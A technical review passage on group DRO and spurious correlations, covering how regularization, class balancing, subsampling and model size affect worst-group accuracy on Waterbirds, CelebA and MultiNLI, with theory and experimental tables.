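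The changes accumulate, because each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of the losses sampled from it so far. If the algorithm visited every group 20 times and the losses stayed at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for the other groups, waterbirds on land would have 94% of the weight. In practice, their loss would fall as the model trained on them. Once the groups have equal losses, the weights stay about the same.

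An earlier version of the algorithm, which Oren and colleagues developed for text, picked the group with the highest average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and their gradual update avoids abrupt switches between groups. Their version uses small batches instead of single examples, and takes less than 5% more time per epoch than training to minimize the average loss.

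They also proved how fast the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the remaining gap after *T* steps, for a model whose parameters are the average over all those steps. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m\right)}{T}}$$

where the three constants *B* are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Doubling the number of groups takes slightly more than four times as many to keep it the same, which becomes expensive when there are many groups. Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, reduced this cost by drawing groups in proportion to their current weights, so that the algorithm spends more of its samples on the groups that matter.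 The number of steps then grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups instead of its square. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better.

All these guarantees assume that the loss is a convex function of the parameters, so they don't apply to neural networks. Even for convex losses, they cover only how well the algorithm minimizes the worst group's loss under the distributions it samples from. When the algorithm reuses the same training examples, as it does in practice, a low loss on them may not carry over to new examples.

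### Results with and without strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard vision network, on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. They compared average training and group DRO under standard settings, with a strong L2 penalty, and with early stopping. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Setting | Dataset | Average accuracy, average training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, average training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
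|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
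| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, because both it and average training already fit the training data in every group almost perfectly. On CelebA, average training reached 99.9% accuracy on the worst group's training pictures, and group DRO reached 100%. With training losses this close to zero, step 2 of the algorithm barely changes the group weights and step 4 barely changes the parameters. Accuracy on the worst group's test pictures was only 41.1%, a generalization gap of nearly 59 percentage points, and nothing in the group DRO objective would reduce that gap.

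The two methods diverge when regularization is strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds, so the network could no longer fit every picture. Average training then lost accuracy on the group that contributed least to the average loss. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy fell to 40.4% on the training pictures and was 37.8% on the test pictures. Group DRO kept worst-group accuracy at 93.4% on the training pictures. Most of that carried over to the test pictures, where it was 86.7%, because the penalty had also narrowed the generalization gap.

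Regularization without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of models trained to minimize average loss fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping, while their average accuracy stayed above 93%.

With early stopping, Sagawa and colleagues trained for one epoch on the image datasets (instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA) and three epochs on MultiNLI (instead of 20). Three epochs is a normal length for fine-tuning BERT, so group DRO worked on MultiNLI with the usual recipe and failed only when training continued well beyond it. Stronger L2 penalties did not help BERT at any of the seven strengths they tried. What counts as strong regularization therefore depends on the model, and developers have to determine it by testing.

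Waterbirds fits the general account less well. Under standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there to 76.9%, from 60.0% with empirical risk minimization, although both methods classified every training picture correctly. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, but that is true only of the other two datasets. Two models with almost no training loss score nearly the same on the objective, but they may still differ because they were trained differently. The batch normalization in ResNet50 might have preserved some effect of the group weights, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiment, but the CelebA network also used it and showed no difference between the methods.

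Zhai, Dan and colleagues later proved, in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), that the two methods do end at the same model under certain conditions. Their simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Every training step changes the parameters by some combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, training from a given starting point can reach only one set of parameters that fits every example exactly. Any method that starts from the same point and brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at those parameters, whatever weights it uses and however they change during training. They demonstrated this with a linear model trained on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average training, fixed weights and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters.

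Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks and added an L2 penalty. If the regularized model's training loss falls below a small number ε, its output on any new input differs from that of a model trained to minimize average loss by at most an amount proportional to √ε. A penalty can therefore make a difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data, which agrees with the results on CelebA. The proofs assume no early stopping and networks far wider than those in use, so they don't rule out the gain on Waterbirds. But Zhai and colleagues also cite two benchmark studies on more realistic data in which robust methods, even with early stopping, did not do significantly better than average-loss training.

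### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, the generalization gap differs between groups. On Waterbirds, the gap in accuracy was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. If a model is equally good on the training data of both groups, it will do worse on new cases from the small one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss before taking the maximum:

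$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here $\hat L_g$ is the training loss of group *g*, $n_g$ is its number of training examples and *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. The square root comes from statistical learning theory, where upper bounds on the generalization gap typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. With *C* = 2, the added term is 0.27 for a group of 56 pictures and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Training therefore prioritizes the larger group over the smaller one only if the larger group's training loss is more than 0.23 higher.

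This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps were more even, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting *C* too high improves accuracy on the small groups at the expense of the large ones, as happened at *C* = 4 on Waterbirds. The formula has no theory for choosing *C*, so Sagawa and colleagues tried values from 0 to 5 and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The adjustment would have no effect when training on average loss, because adding a constant to an average doesn't change which parameters minimize it.

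The maximum can also favor a group that no model could predict well. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, correct for this in medical prediction, where some patients have had less informative tests than others. They estimate the lowest loss that a model could achieve for each group and subtract it from the group's loss, so that training prioritizes the group with the most room for improvement. The size adjustment, by contrast, allows for error that is not visible in the training data.

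### Group DRO and fixed weights compared

Group DRO changes its weights during training, which raises the question of whether a developer could get the same model by choosing good weights at the start. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a strong form of reweighting that draws examples from every group equally often. They tried the same range of L2 penalties for each method and stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. They also allowed group DRO to use the size adjustment at one penalty strength per image dataset. The figures are worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard errors in parentheses.

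| Dataset | Average training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

This is a fairer measure of what group DRO adds than the earlier table, because each method could use the settings that suited it. Group DRO gains 28, 41 and 11 percentage points over average training, and its average accuracy is 1.4 to 3.5 points lower.

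On the two image datasets, reweighting achieved most of the gain. It trailed group DRO by 5.6 points on CelebA, but the standard errors imply that the worst group had only about 180 test images, so the difference could be partly chance. The standard errors also account only for the limited number of test examples, not for how much the results would vary if Sagawa and colleagues repeated the training.

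The difference between reweighting and group DRO is much clearer on MultiNLI. Reweighting did slightly worse than average training in both average and worst-group accuracy. Equal sampling increases the weight of the smallest group most, even though that group may not be the hardest. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the model put too much emphasis on the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this because its weights depend on the losses, so a small group that the model already handles well gains little weight.

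Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, some set of fixed weights makes the group DRO solution also minimize the weighted average loss. But finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem, and weights based on group size are only a guess at them.

For non-convex losses, there may be no fixed weights that make reweighting select the same model as the worst-group objective. Suppose training must choose among three models and there are only two examples, each its own group. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on them, model B has 1 and 0, and model C has 0.6 on both. The worst-group objective selects C, whose highest loss is 0.6. C's weighted loss is also 0.6 under any fixed weights that sum to one. But one example has at least half the weight, and the model with zero loss on it has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. Reweighting therefore always selects A or B, whose highest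 loss is 1. Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample uses two curves with these same worst-case losses.

This could not happen if the losses were convex, because the parameters halfway between A and B would then give a loss of at most 0.5 on each example, which is better than C. Neural network losses need not be convex. The counterexample shows a limitation of fixed weights, but the group DRO algorithm might not find C either, since its convergence proof also assumes convexity. How often the problem arises in practice is an empirical question, and results on the image datasets suggest that good fixed weights can come close to group DRO.

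### Imperfect groups and later tests

All these results depend on knowing the misleading attribute. To test the effect of errors in the groups, Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with lipstick labels in place of gender labels and added four irrelevant attributes (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Together with hair color, these five attributes make 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for average training with the same penalty. The unnecessary groups therefore did limited harm. The test is less informative about missing attributes, because lipstick is closely related to gender and a developer who overlooks a problem may not have such a substitute.

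Later comparisons have been less favorable than the first results. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO improved the average accuracy across groups on most datasets, but usually by less than two other correction methods. On one artificial dataset, the model misclassified nearly all minority examples before the correction and classified about half of them correctly afterward, but its accuracy on the majority groups fell.

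In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) applied group DRO to language models that label sentences in messages between patients and their doctors. Their groups were nine kinds of communication, with between 26 and 930 annotations each. On the three smaller of four Llama models, standard group DRO lowered the scores for the main labels by an average of 1.9 points. They attribute this partly to noisy weights, since a small batch may contain few or no examples of a rare group. Their version averages each group's loss over many steps and gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult. Stronger regularization lowered the validation loss in all nine groups and narrowed the range across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

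## Why larger models did worse on minority groups, 2020

Group DRO's dependence on regularization suggests that model size matters too, since a small enough model can't fit every training example even without a regularization penalty. Larger models are usually more accurate on average, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that they can have much higher error on minority groups than smaller ones, even when training gives every group the same total weight.

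### Making the models larger

The experiments used CelebA and Waterbirds, and the researchers trained all the models in the main comparison with reweighting. On CelebA, they trained versions of ResNet10, a small vision network, with increasing numbers of units in each layer. On Waterbirds, they used a pretrained network to turn each picture into a fixed list of numbers. They then computed random combinations of those numbers, called random features, and trained only a linear classifier on them. They made this model larger by increasing the number of random features.

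On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while wide networks had errors over 60%, worse than guessing between two hair colors at random. Average test error fell over the same range, so a developer who looked only at the average would have picked a wide network. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among models that fit every training picture.

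Models trained to minimize average loss had a high worst-group error at every size, so the small models owed their advantage to reweighting, and the large ones lost that advantage. Byrd and Lipton's finding that weights lose their effect explains why reweighting a large network gives nearly the same result as minimizing average loss. But it doesn't explain why the resulting classifier does badly on the minority group, since a network could also fit every training picture by recognizing the birds.

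### A simulation with two controls

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues generated artificial data to find out which properties of the data matter. Each example had a label *y* and an attribute *a*, both either +1 or −1, which were equal in the majority groups and opposite in the minority groups. One part of the input, the true feature, was *y* plus noise. Another part, the spurious feature, was *a* plus less noise. Of the 3,000 training examples, 90% were in the majority groups. Small models reached a worst-group error of 28.5%, while models large enough to fit every training example had about 55%.

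The researchers then varied the majority's share of the data. They also varied how informative the spurious feature is about the attribute compared with how informative the true feature is about the label. They measured this by dividing the noise variance of the true feature by that of the spurious one, so a high ratio means that the spurious feature is much less noisy than the true one.

Extra size did more harm as either quantity increased. When the groups were equally large, or the ratio was low enough, the effect reversed and larger models had a lower worst-group error than small ones. Size is therefore harmful only in combination with certain data. (Later experiments with other networks and datasets did not always find the harm at all.)

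### Which perfect fit training finds

The explanation starts with linear classifiers, which multiply the input by a list of parameters **w** and predict the class from the sign of the resulting score. If the input has more numbers than there are training examples, many choices of **w** usually classify every training example correctly. Their predictions on new examples can differ greatly, so it matters which one training finds.

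Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The usual classification loss falls exponentially as an example's score improves, so an example with a score of 5 affects the gradient about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. As all the scores grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the gradient, and training keeps moving the boundary away from them.

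Xu and colleagues proved that reweighted training approaches the same classifier as unweighted training. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* gives a simple reason. Multiplying an example's loss by three is the same as including the example three times, and since the copies all lie at the same point, the maximum-margin boundary does not move.

The maximum-margin classifier also has the smallest parameters in a particular sense. Multiplying **w** by a positive number doesn't change any prediction, so one can scale it until the nearest example has a score of exactly 1 in the correct direction. The distance from that example to the boundary is then 1/‖**w**‖, where ‖**w**‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Making the distance as large as possible means making the norm as small as possible:

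$$\min_{\mathbf w}\ \|\mathbf w\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_i\,\mathbf w^{\top}x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

Training approaches this solution very slowly, even after the loss is close to zero, so in practice it may stop well short. Soudry and colleagues also note that other training algorithms, such as the widely used Adam, can approach a different solution. For neural networks, the argument is therefore a guide to what may happen rather than a proof.

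### The cost of memorizing an example

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used a second artificial dataset to connect the norm with the minority group. Each input contains one number for the true feature, one for the spurious feature and *N* numbers of pure noise. The noise is unrelated to the label, but it differs for every example and can therefore identify each one, much as a scratch might identify a photograph.

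When *N* is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to **w** therefore changes that example's score and leaves the others almost unchanged. Training can correct any example that the two features misclassify by adding such a multiple, which is what memorization means in this setting. The correction does nothing for new examples, which have different noise.

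Each correction increases the norm. Let σ² be the squared length of a noise vector. Raising one example's score by Δ requires adding Δ/σ² times its noise vector, which adds Δ²/σ² to the squared norm. Write $m_i$ for the score that the two features alone give example *i*, counted as positive if it is in the correct direction. Every score must reach at least 1, so if the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular, the smallest possible squared norm is

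$$\|\mathbf w\|^2\;=\;w_{\text{true}}^2+w_{\text{spurious}}^2+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-m_i)^2$$

The sum has one term for each training example and no group weights, like an ordinary unweighted training loss for a classifier with two inputs. A large model trained with reweighting therefore treats the true and spurious features much as a small model would without reweighting. The majority groups dominate the sum because they contain most of the examples.

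A classifier can keep its norm low in two simple ways. It can rely on the spurious feature, which works for the whole majority, and memorize the minority. It can also rely on the true feature and memorize the outliers, which are the examples in any group whose true feature points the wrong way. The second classifier is much better on new minority examples, but it has the larger norm if outliers outnumber the minority.

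Without the noise inputs, a classifier cannot memorize anything. Reweighting gives minority examples half of the total weight, and the spurious feature is wrong for those examples, so the classifier can achieve a low reweighted loss only by using the true feature.

### The theorem

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this difference in size can produce a large difference in error. Let $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ be the numbers of majority and minority examples. The first half of their Theorem 1 covers large models and has these conditions:

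- The majority makes up at least 1 − 1/2001 of the data, which means at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, and $n_{\text{min}}$ is at least 100.
- The noise in the true feature has a variance of at least 1.
- The noise in the spurious feature has a variance of at most $1/(16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$.
- The noise inputs have an expected squared length σ² of at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, so that memorizing isn't too cheap.

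For every *N* above some threshold, the minimum-norm classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability over the random training data.

The second half concerns the small model, which has no irrelevant inputs (*N* = 0). The majority share is 1 − 1/2001, the true feature's noise variance is 1, and the spurious feature has no noise. As both groups grow without limit, the classifier trained with reweighting has a worst-group error below 1/4. Adding enough irrelevant inputs therefore raises the guaranteed worst-group error from below 25% to at least 67%.

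These conditions are much more extreme than those in the image datasets. With 100 minority examples, the theorem needs at least 200,000 majority examples. The noise in the spurious feature can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.06, compared with at least 1 for the true feature. The theorem also gives no usable figure for how large *N* must be. The simulation is better evidence that the same thing happens under milder conditions, since its ratio was only nine to one.

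### Counting the memorized examples

A simplified illustration shows why the balance of the groups matters. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, of which 100 are in the minority group. The spurious feature always equals the attribute, and the true feature equals the label plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that memorizing a misclassified example always adds the same amount to the classifier's norm and that the other examples add nothing, so the classifier with the smallest norm memorizes the fewest examples.

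A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize the 100 minority examples. One that relies on the true feature has to memorize about 1,590 examples, because 15.9% of examples have noise more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which puts them on the wrong side. Minimum norm therefore favors the spurious feature, although the resulting classifier is wrong on every new minority example and the alternative is wrong on only 15.9% of them.

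| Training data | Memorized when relying on the spurious feature | Memorized when relying on the true feature |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 majority, 100 minority | 100 | about 1,590 |
| Random tenth: 990 majority, 10 minority | 10 | about 159 |
| Subsampled: 100 majority, 100 minority | 100 | about 32 |

Subsampling the majority to 100 examples removes most of the outliers but no minority examples, so relying on the true feature now requires less memorization than relying on the spurious one. Neither discarding data at random nor reweighting helps, because the first reduces the numbers of outliers and minority examples in proportion and the second changes neither number.

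Another way to change the simulation's result is to reduce the true feature's noise, which leaves fewer outliers. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 1, only about 62 of the original 10,000 examples would be on the wrong side. That is fewer than 100, so minimum norm would favor the true feature without any subsampling.

The counts omit part of what adds to the norm. An example on the correct side can still add to it if its score has to be raised to 1, and badly misclassified examples add more than others. The formula for the squared norm includes both effects. With σ² = 1, the smallest squared norm on the original data is about 400 for a classifier that ignores the true feature and 4,600 for one that ignores the spurious feature. After subsampling, the figures are 200 and 93, so the order still reverses. The actual minimum-norm classifier can combine the two features,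 which neither calculation allows.

### Subsampling on CelebA

If the argument is right, subsampling should work for large networks even though reweighting does not. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CelebA by discarding pictures at random until all four groups were the size of the smallest. This left 5,548 training pictures, 3.4% of the total. Large networks trained on these pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1%. When networks were trained on all the data with reweighting, the error was 60% for wide networks and 25.6% for the narrowest one.

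With subsampling, increasing the model's size lowered the worst-group error. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation. Reweighting and subsampling give the groups the same proportions in the training loss, and subsampling does so with much less data. If only the minority's influence on the loss mattered, there would be no reason to expect this difference between the two methods.

Subsampling is still wasteful because it discards training data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues describe a tension between using all the data and using a large model. Each lowers average error, but in their experiments the combination gave a high worst-group error. Subsampling also needs group labels for the training data. On CelebA, group DRO with tuned regularization had reached a worst-group error of 11.1% the year before, compared with 15.1% for subsampling, but it used a larger, pretrained network,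 so the two figures do not show which method is better.

### Changing the loss

The argument depends on both the loss and the model's size. Under the usual loss, a group weight acts like a constant offset to the group's scores, and its effect shrinks as all the scores grow.

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyzed a loss that instead multiplies each example's score by a factor set for its group. The factor is smaller for the minority, so minority examples need higher scores than majority examples to reach the same loss, and the gap widens as scores increase. In their setting, suitable factors are roughly proportional to the groups' shares of the data. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its scores must be about 99 times as high as the majority's.

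They studied artificial data similar to the data used in 2020 and proved an upper bound on the worst-group error that can shrink toward zero as the model grows, no matter how unequal the groups are. For a loss that only adds a constant to the scores, they proved that the error stays above a fixed level when the groups are unequal and the spurious feature is strong. A large model can therefore fit every example and still do well on the minority. However, the upper bound requires the true feature's signal to be at least as strong as the spurious feature's, which excludes the case where the 2020 simulation found the most harm.

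### Memorization without a noisy true feature

In the counting argument, the true feature is at a disadvantage because it is noisy. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) showed that a large model can ignore a true feature even when it predicts every label correctly. They trained the model to minimize average loss on similar data, in which a spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the training examples and had five times the scale of the true feature.

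When the inputs contained no noise specific to each example, the classifier learned the spurious feature first because that feature had a larger scale. The minority examples still had a high loss, which the classifier could lower only by using the true feature, so it ended up working for all groups. When the inputs did contain such noise, the classifier memorized the minority examples instead. The loss fell to zero, so learning the true feature could not lower it further.

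Scale can have the same effect as noise because a feature with five times the scale needs only a fifth of the weight to produce the same score, which adds 1/25 as much to the squared norm. If the noise vectors are long enough that memorizing examples adds little to the norm, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature and memorizes the exceptions can have a smaller norm than one that relies on a perfectly predictive but small true feature. Bayat and colleagues proved that, under certain limits on the amounts of data and noise, the classifier predicts the attribute instead of the label on nearly every new example.

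Evidence that real networks memorize minority examples in this way is more limited. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for individual parts of a network that affect accuracy on minority groups. They trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds to minimize average loss, then switched off the one to three channels with the largest gradients for each group. A channel is a set of units that detect the same pattern across the picture. Accuracy on the training pictures changed by up to 12.0 percentage points for the minority groups, but by at most 2.2 for the majority groups.

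Test accuracy on the minority changed less than training accuracy, as expected if these channels stored particular training pictures. But even before the channels were switched off, the network correctly classified only 48% of the training pictures of landbirds on water and 70% of those of waterbirds on land. The experiment therefore shows that a few channels matter more to the minority than to the majority, in a network that hadn't reached the perfect fit to training data that the 2020 theory assumes.

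### Spurious correlations in regression

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) develops a theory that does not require groups or perfectly separated classes. The model predicts a number from a true feature and a spurious feature correlated with it, each of which can be a vector. Training minimizes the average squared error plus an L2 penalty of strength λ.

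To measure how much the model relies on the spurious feature, they replace the true feature in an input with one from an unrelated example. If the output still varies with the original label, the variation can only come from the spurious feature. The covariance between the output and the original label measures how much spurious correlation the model has learned.

Linear regression without a penalty puts zero weight on the spurious feature, because that feature doesn't improve predictions once the true feature has the correct weight. With a penalty on large weights, the model may use both features, because splitting the weight between two correlated features can incur a smaller penalty than putting a large weight on one.

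A case with one number per feature shows the effect. Let the label equal the true feature, which has variance 1. Let the spurious feature have variance *v* and covariance *c* with the true one. With unlimited data, the best weight on the spurious feature is

$$w_{\text{spurious}}=\frac{c\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(v+\lambda)-c^2}$$

This weight is zero when λ is zero and positive for any positive λ. If the correlation between the features is 0.9, λ is 1, and both features have the same variance, the learned spurious correlation, which equals *c* times this weight, is 0.25. If the spurious feature instead has three times the standard deviation of the other, the learned correlation rises to 0.57, because a feature with larger values needs less weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Bombari and Mondelli call such a feature simpler, and in the general case they measure simplicity by how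 much the feature varies in each direction. Their theory agrees with Bayat and colleagues' about the role of scale.

With limited data, some penalty usually improves predictions on new cases from the same distribution. But Bombari and Mondelli proved that the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty still increases the learned spurious correlation. A developer who tunes the penalty for average performance will therefore get a model that relies more on the spurious feature than it would with a weaker penalty.

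For larger models, they analyzed random-features models, which the 2020 experiments also used for Waterbirds. An overparameterized random-features model behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty, even if the developer sets the model's own penalty, λ, to zero. It can therefore rely on the spurious feature when linear regression on the same data without a penalty would not. The formula for the 2020 model has a similar structure. The large classifier's use of the two features is the solution to a small penalized problem, with σ² as the strength of the penalty.

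This confirms that a large model can favor an easy feature because of its size, without explicit regularization. It also makes the 2020 account more general, since the reliance varies continuously with the data and doesn't require a rare group, a classification loss or individually memorized exceptions. It does not confirm the main comparison in the 2020 experiments, where large models did worse than small models trained with reweighting, because Bombari and Mondelli studied training on the average loss.

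The effect of a penalty depends on the objective, so their result need not conflict with the finding that group DRO needs strong regularization. In the 2019 experiments on Waterbirds, a strong L2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under average training, as the regression theory would suggest, but raised it under group DRO, which directly penalizes errors on the worst group.

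## Later tests of the model-size finding, from 2021

The 2020 finding that larger models do worse on minority groups came from models trained with reweighting on two image datasets. Reweighting requires group labels, which many developers don't have. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore tested whether larger models also do worse on these groups when trained to minimize the average loss, and found no such harm in any of their main experiments.

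### Larger models under average training

Pham and colleagues tested BERT and three families of vision network (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet), varying the number or width of their layers. They used Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the blond-hair task from CelebA, and a second CelebA task in which the model must recognize lipstick and the misleading attribute is earrings. They started each model from either pretrained or random parameters and trained it until it fit nearly all the training examples.

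With pretrained models, worst-group error fell steadily as model size increased on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but hardly changed on the two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. With models trained from random parameters, size made almost no difference on any task.

These results are compatible with the 2020 experiments, in which increasing model size reduced worst-group accuracy under reweighting, but models trained on the average loss did badly at every size. Pham and colleagues' larger models improved worst-group accuracy under average training, but it remained low. They reported 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI, 10 to 45 points below what group DRO had reached in 2019. They recommend larger pretrained models only to developers who lack group labels.

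Pham and colleagues did not establish why pretraining matters. One possible reason follows from the counting argument of 2020, in which a large model relies on the true feature if that requires less memorization. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has already learned to recognize many kinds of bird. The true feature is less noisy for such a network, so fewer training pictures are outliers. ImageNet has no categories for hair color, which might be why larger pretrained models didn't perform better on CelebA.

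### A theory in which size helps

In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) analyzed a random-features model that predicts a number. The majority and minority have the same distribution of inputs *x*. Apart from noise, the correct output is $\beta_1^{\top}x$ for the majority and $\beta_0^{\top}x$ for the minority. The input does not reveal the group, so no model can predict correctly for both groups.

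Maity and colleagues let the numbers of training examples, inputs and random features grow in fixed proportions, and derived an exact formula for the minority's squared error under average training. This error consists of a variance, which comes from noise in the training labels, and a bias, which would remain without that noise. Once the model had more features than training examples, adding features lowered both parts or left them about the same. They read this trend from plots of the formula and did not prove that it holds in every case.

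The minority's error can still be very high. Suppose the two groups need opposite outputs and the majority makes up 80% of the data. With unlimited data, a linear predictor trained on the average loss gives

$$0.8\,\beta_1^{\top}x+0.2\,\beta_0^{\top}x=-0.6\,\beta_0^{\top}x$$

The predictor's squared error on the minority is 2.56 (1.6²) times that of a model that always outputs zero. Subsampling the majority to the size of the minority makes the two terms cancel, so the predictor outputs zero and the ratio falls to 1. Maity and colleagues likewise found that subsampling helps most when the groups differ strongly. When the groups were similar and the model was large, subsampling did slightly worse than training on all the data.

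Closely related models give different results. In ordinary linear regression with little noise, the minority's error rises as the model grows. In simulations of random-features classification, a larger model lowered the minority's error if the angle between $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ was acute and raised it if the angle was obtuse. When the angle is obtuse, the groups' correct labels differ on more than half of inputs, so most of what a model learns from the majority is wrong for the minority. The obtuse case is closer to the 2020 simulation, although Maity and colleagues' data contain no misleading feature that a better model could learn to ignore.

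### How class balance changes the effect of size

Pham and colleagues trained on the classes in their original proportions. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of model size depends on whether and how a developer balances the classes. Class balancing needs only the class labels. On Waterbirds, it gives waterbirds and landbirds equal influence in training, whatever their backgrounds.

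They compared three methods: discarding examples from the larger class (class subsampling), drawing examples from the smaller class more often (upsampling), and giving the smaller class's loss more weight (class reweighting). They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a pretrained vision network with 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, with 4.4 to 109 million parameters. They did not use early stopping.

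With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 percentage points among models that fit every training example and up to 40 points among models that did not. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, with the largest drop on CivilComments. The effect of size did not consistently change once models fit the training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy kept improving well beyond that point on Waterbirds and CelebA but declined slightly on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, no version of BERT fit the training data perfectly, and larger versions did much better on the worst group.

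The best balancing method depends on which class contains the small groups:

- On CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Class subsampling keeps all 1,387 of their pictures and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.
- On Waterbirds, landbirds on water are a small group within the larger class. Class subsampling reduces them from 184 pictures to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls.

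Upsampling and class reweighting keep all the training data, but on CelebA and CivilComments worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the networks memorized the minority group within the smaller class. On CelebA, each picture of a blond man counts 5.7 times as much as a picture of someone without blond hair, so the network repeatedly trains on the same few pictures.

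They also tried discarding part of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while class subsampling was best on CelebA (74.1%). Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices as choosing by worst-group accuracy.

LaBonte and colleagues then repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, increasing network size now improved worst-group accuracy much more than before. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy but did not change the effect of size. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks did improve on the same task, however. The effect of size therefore depends on the type of network as well as on class balance.

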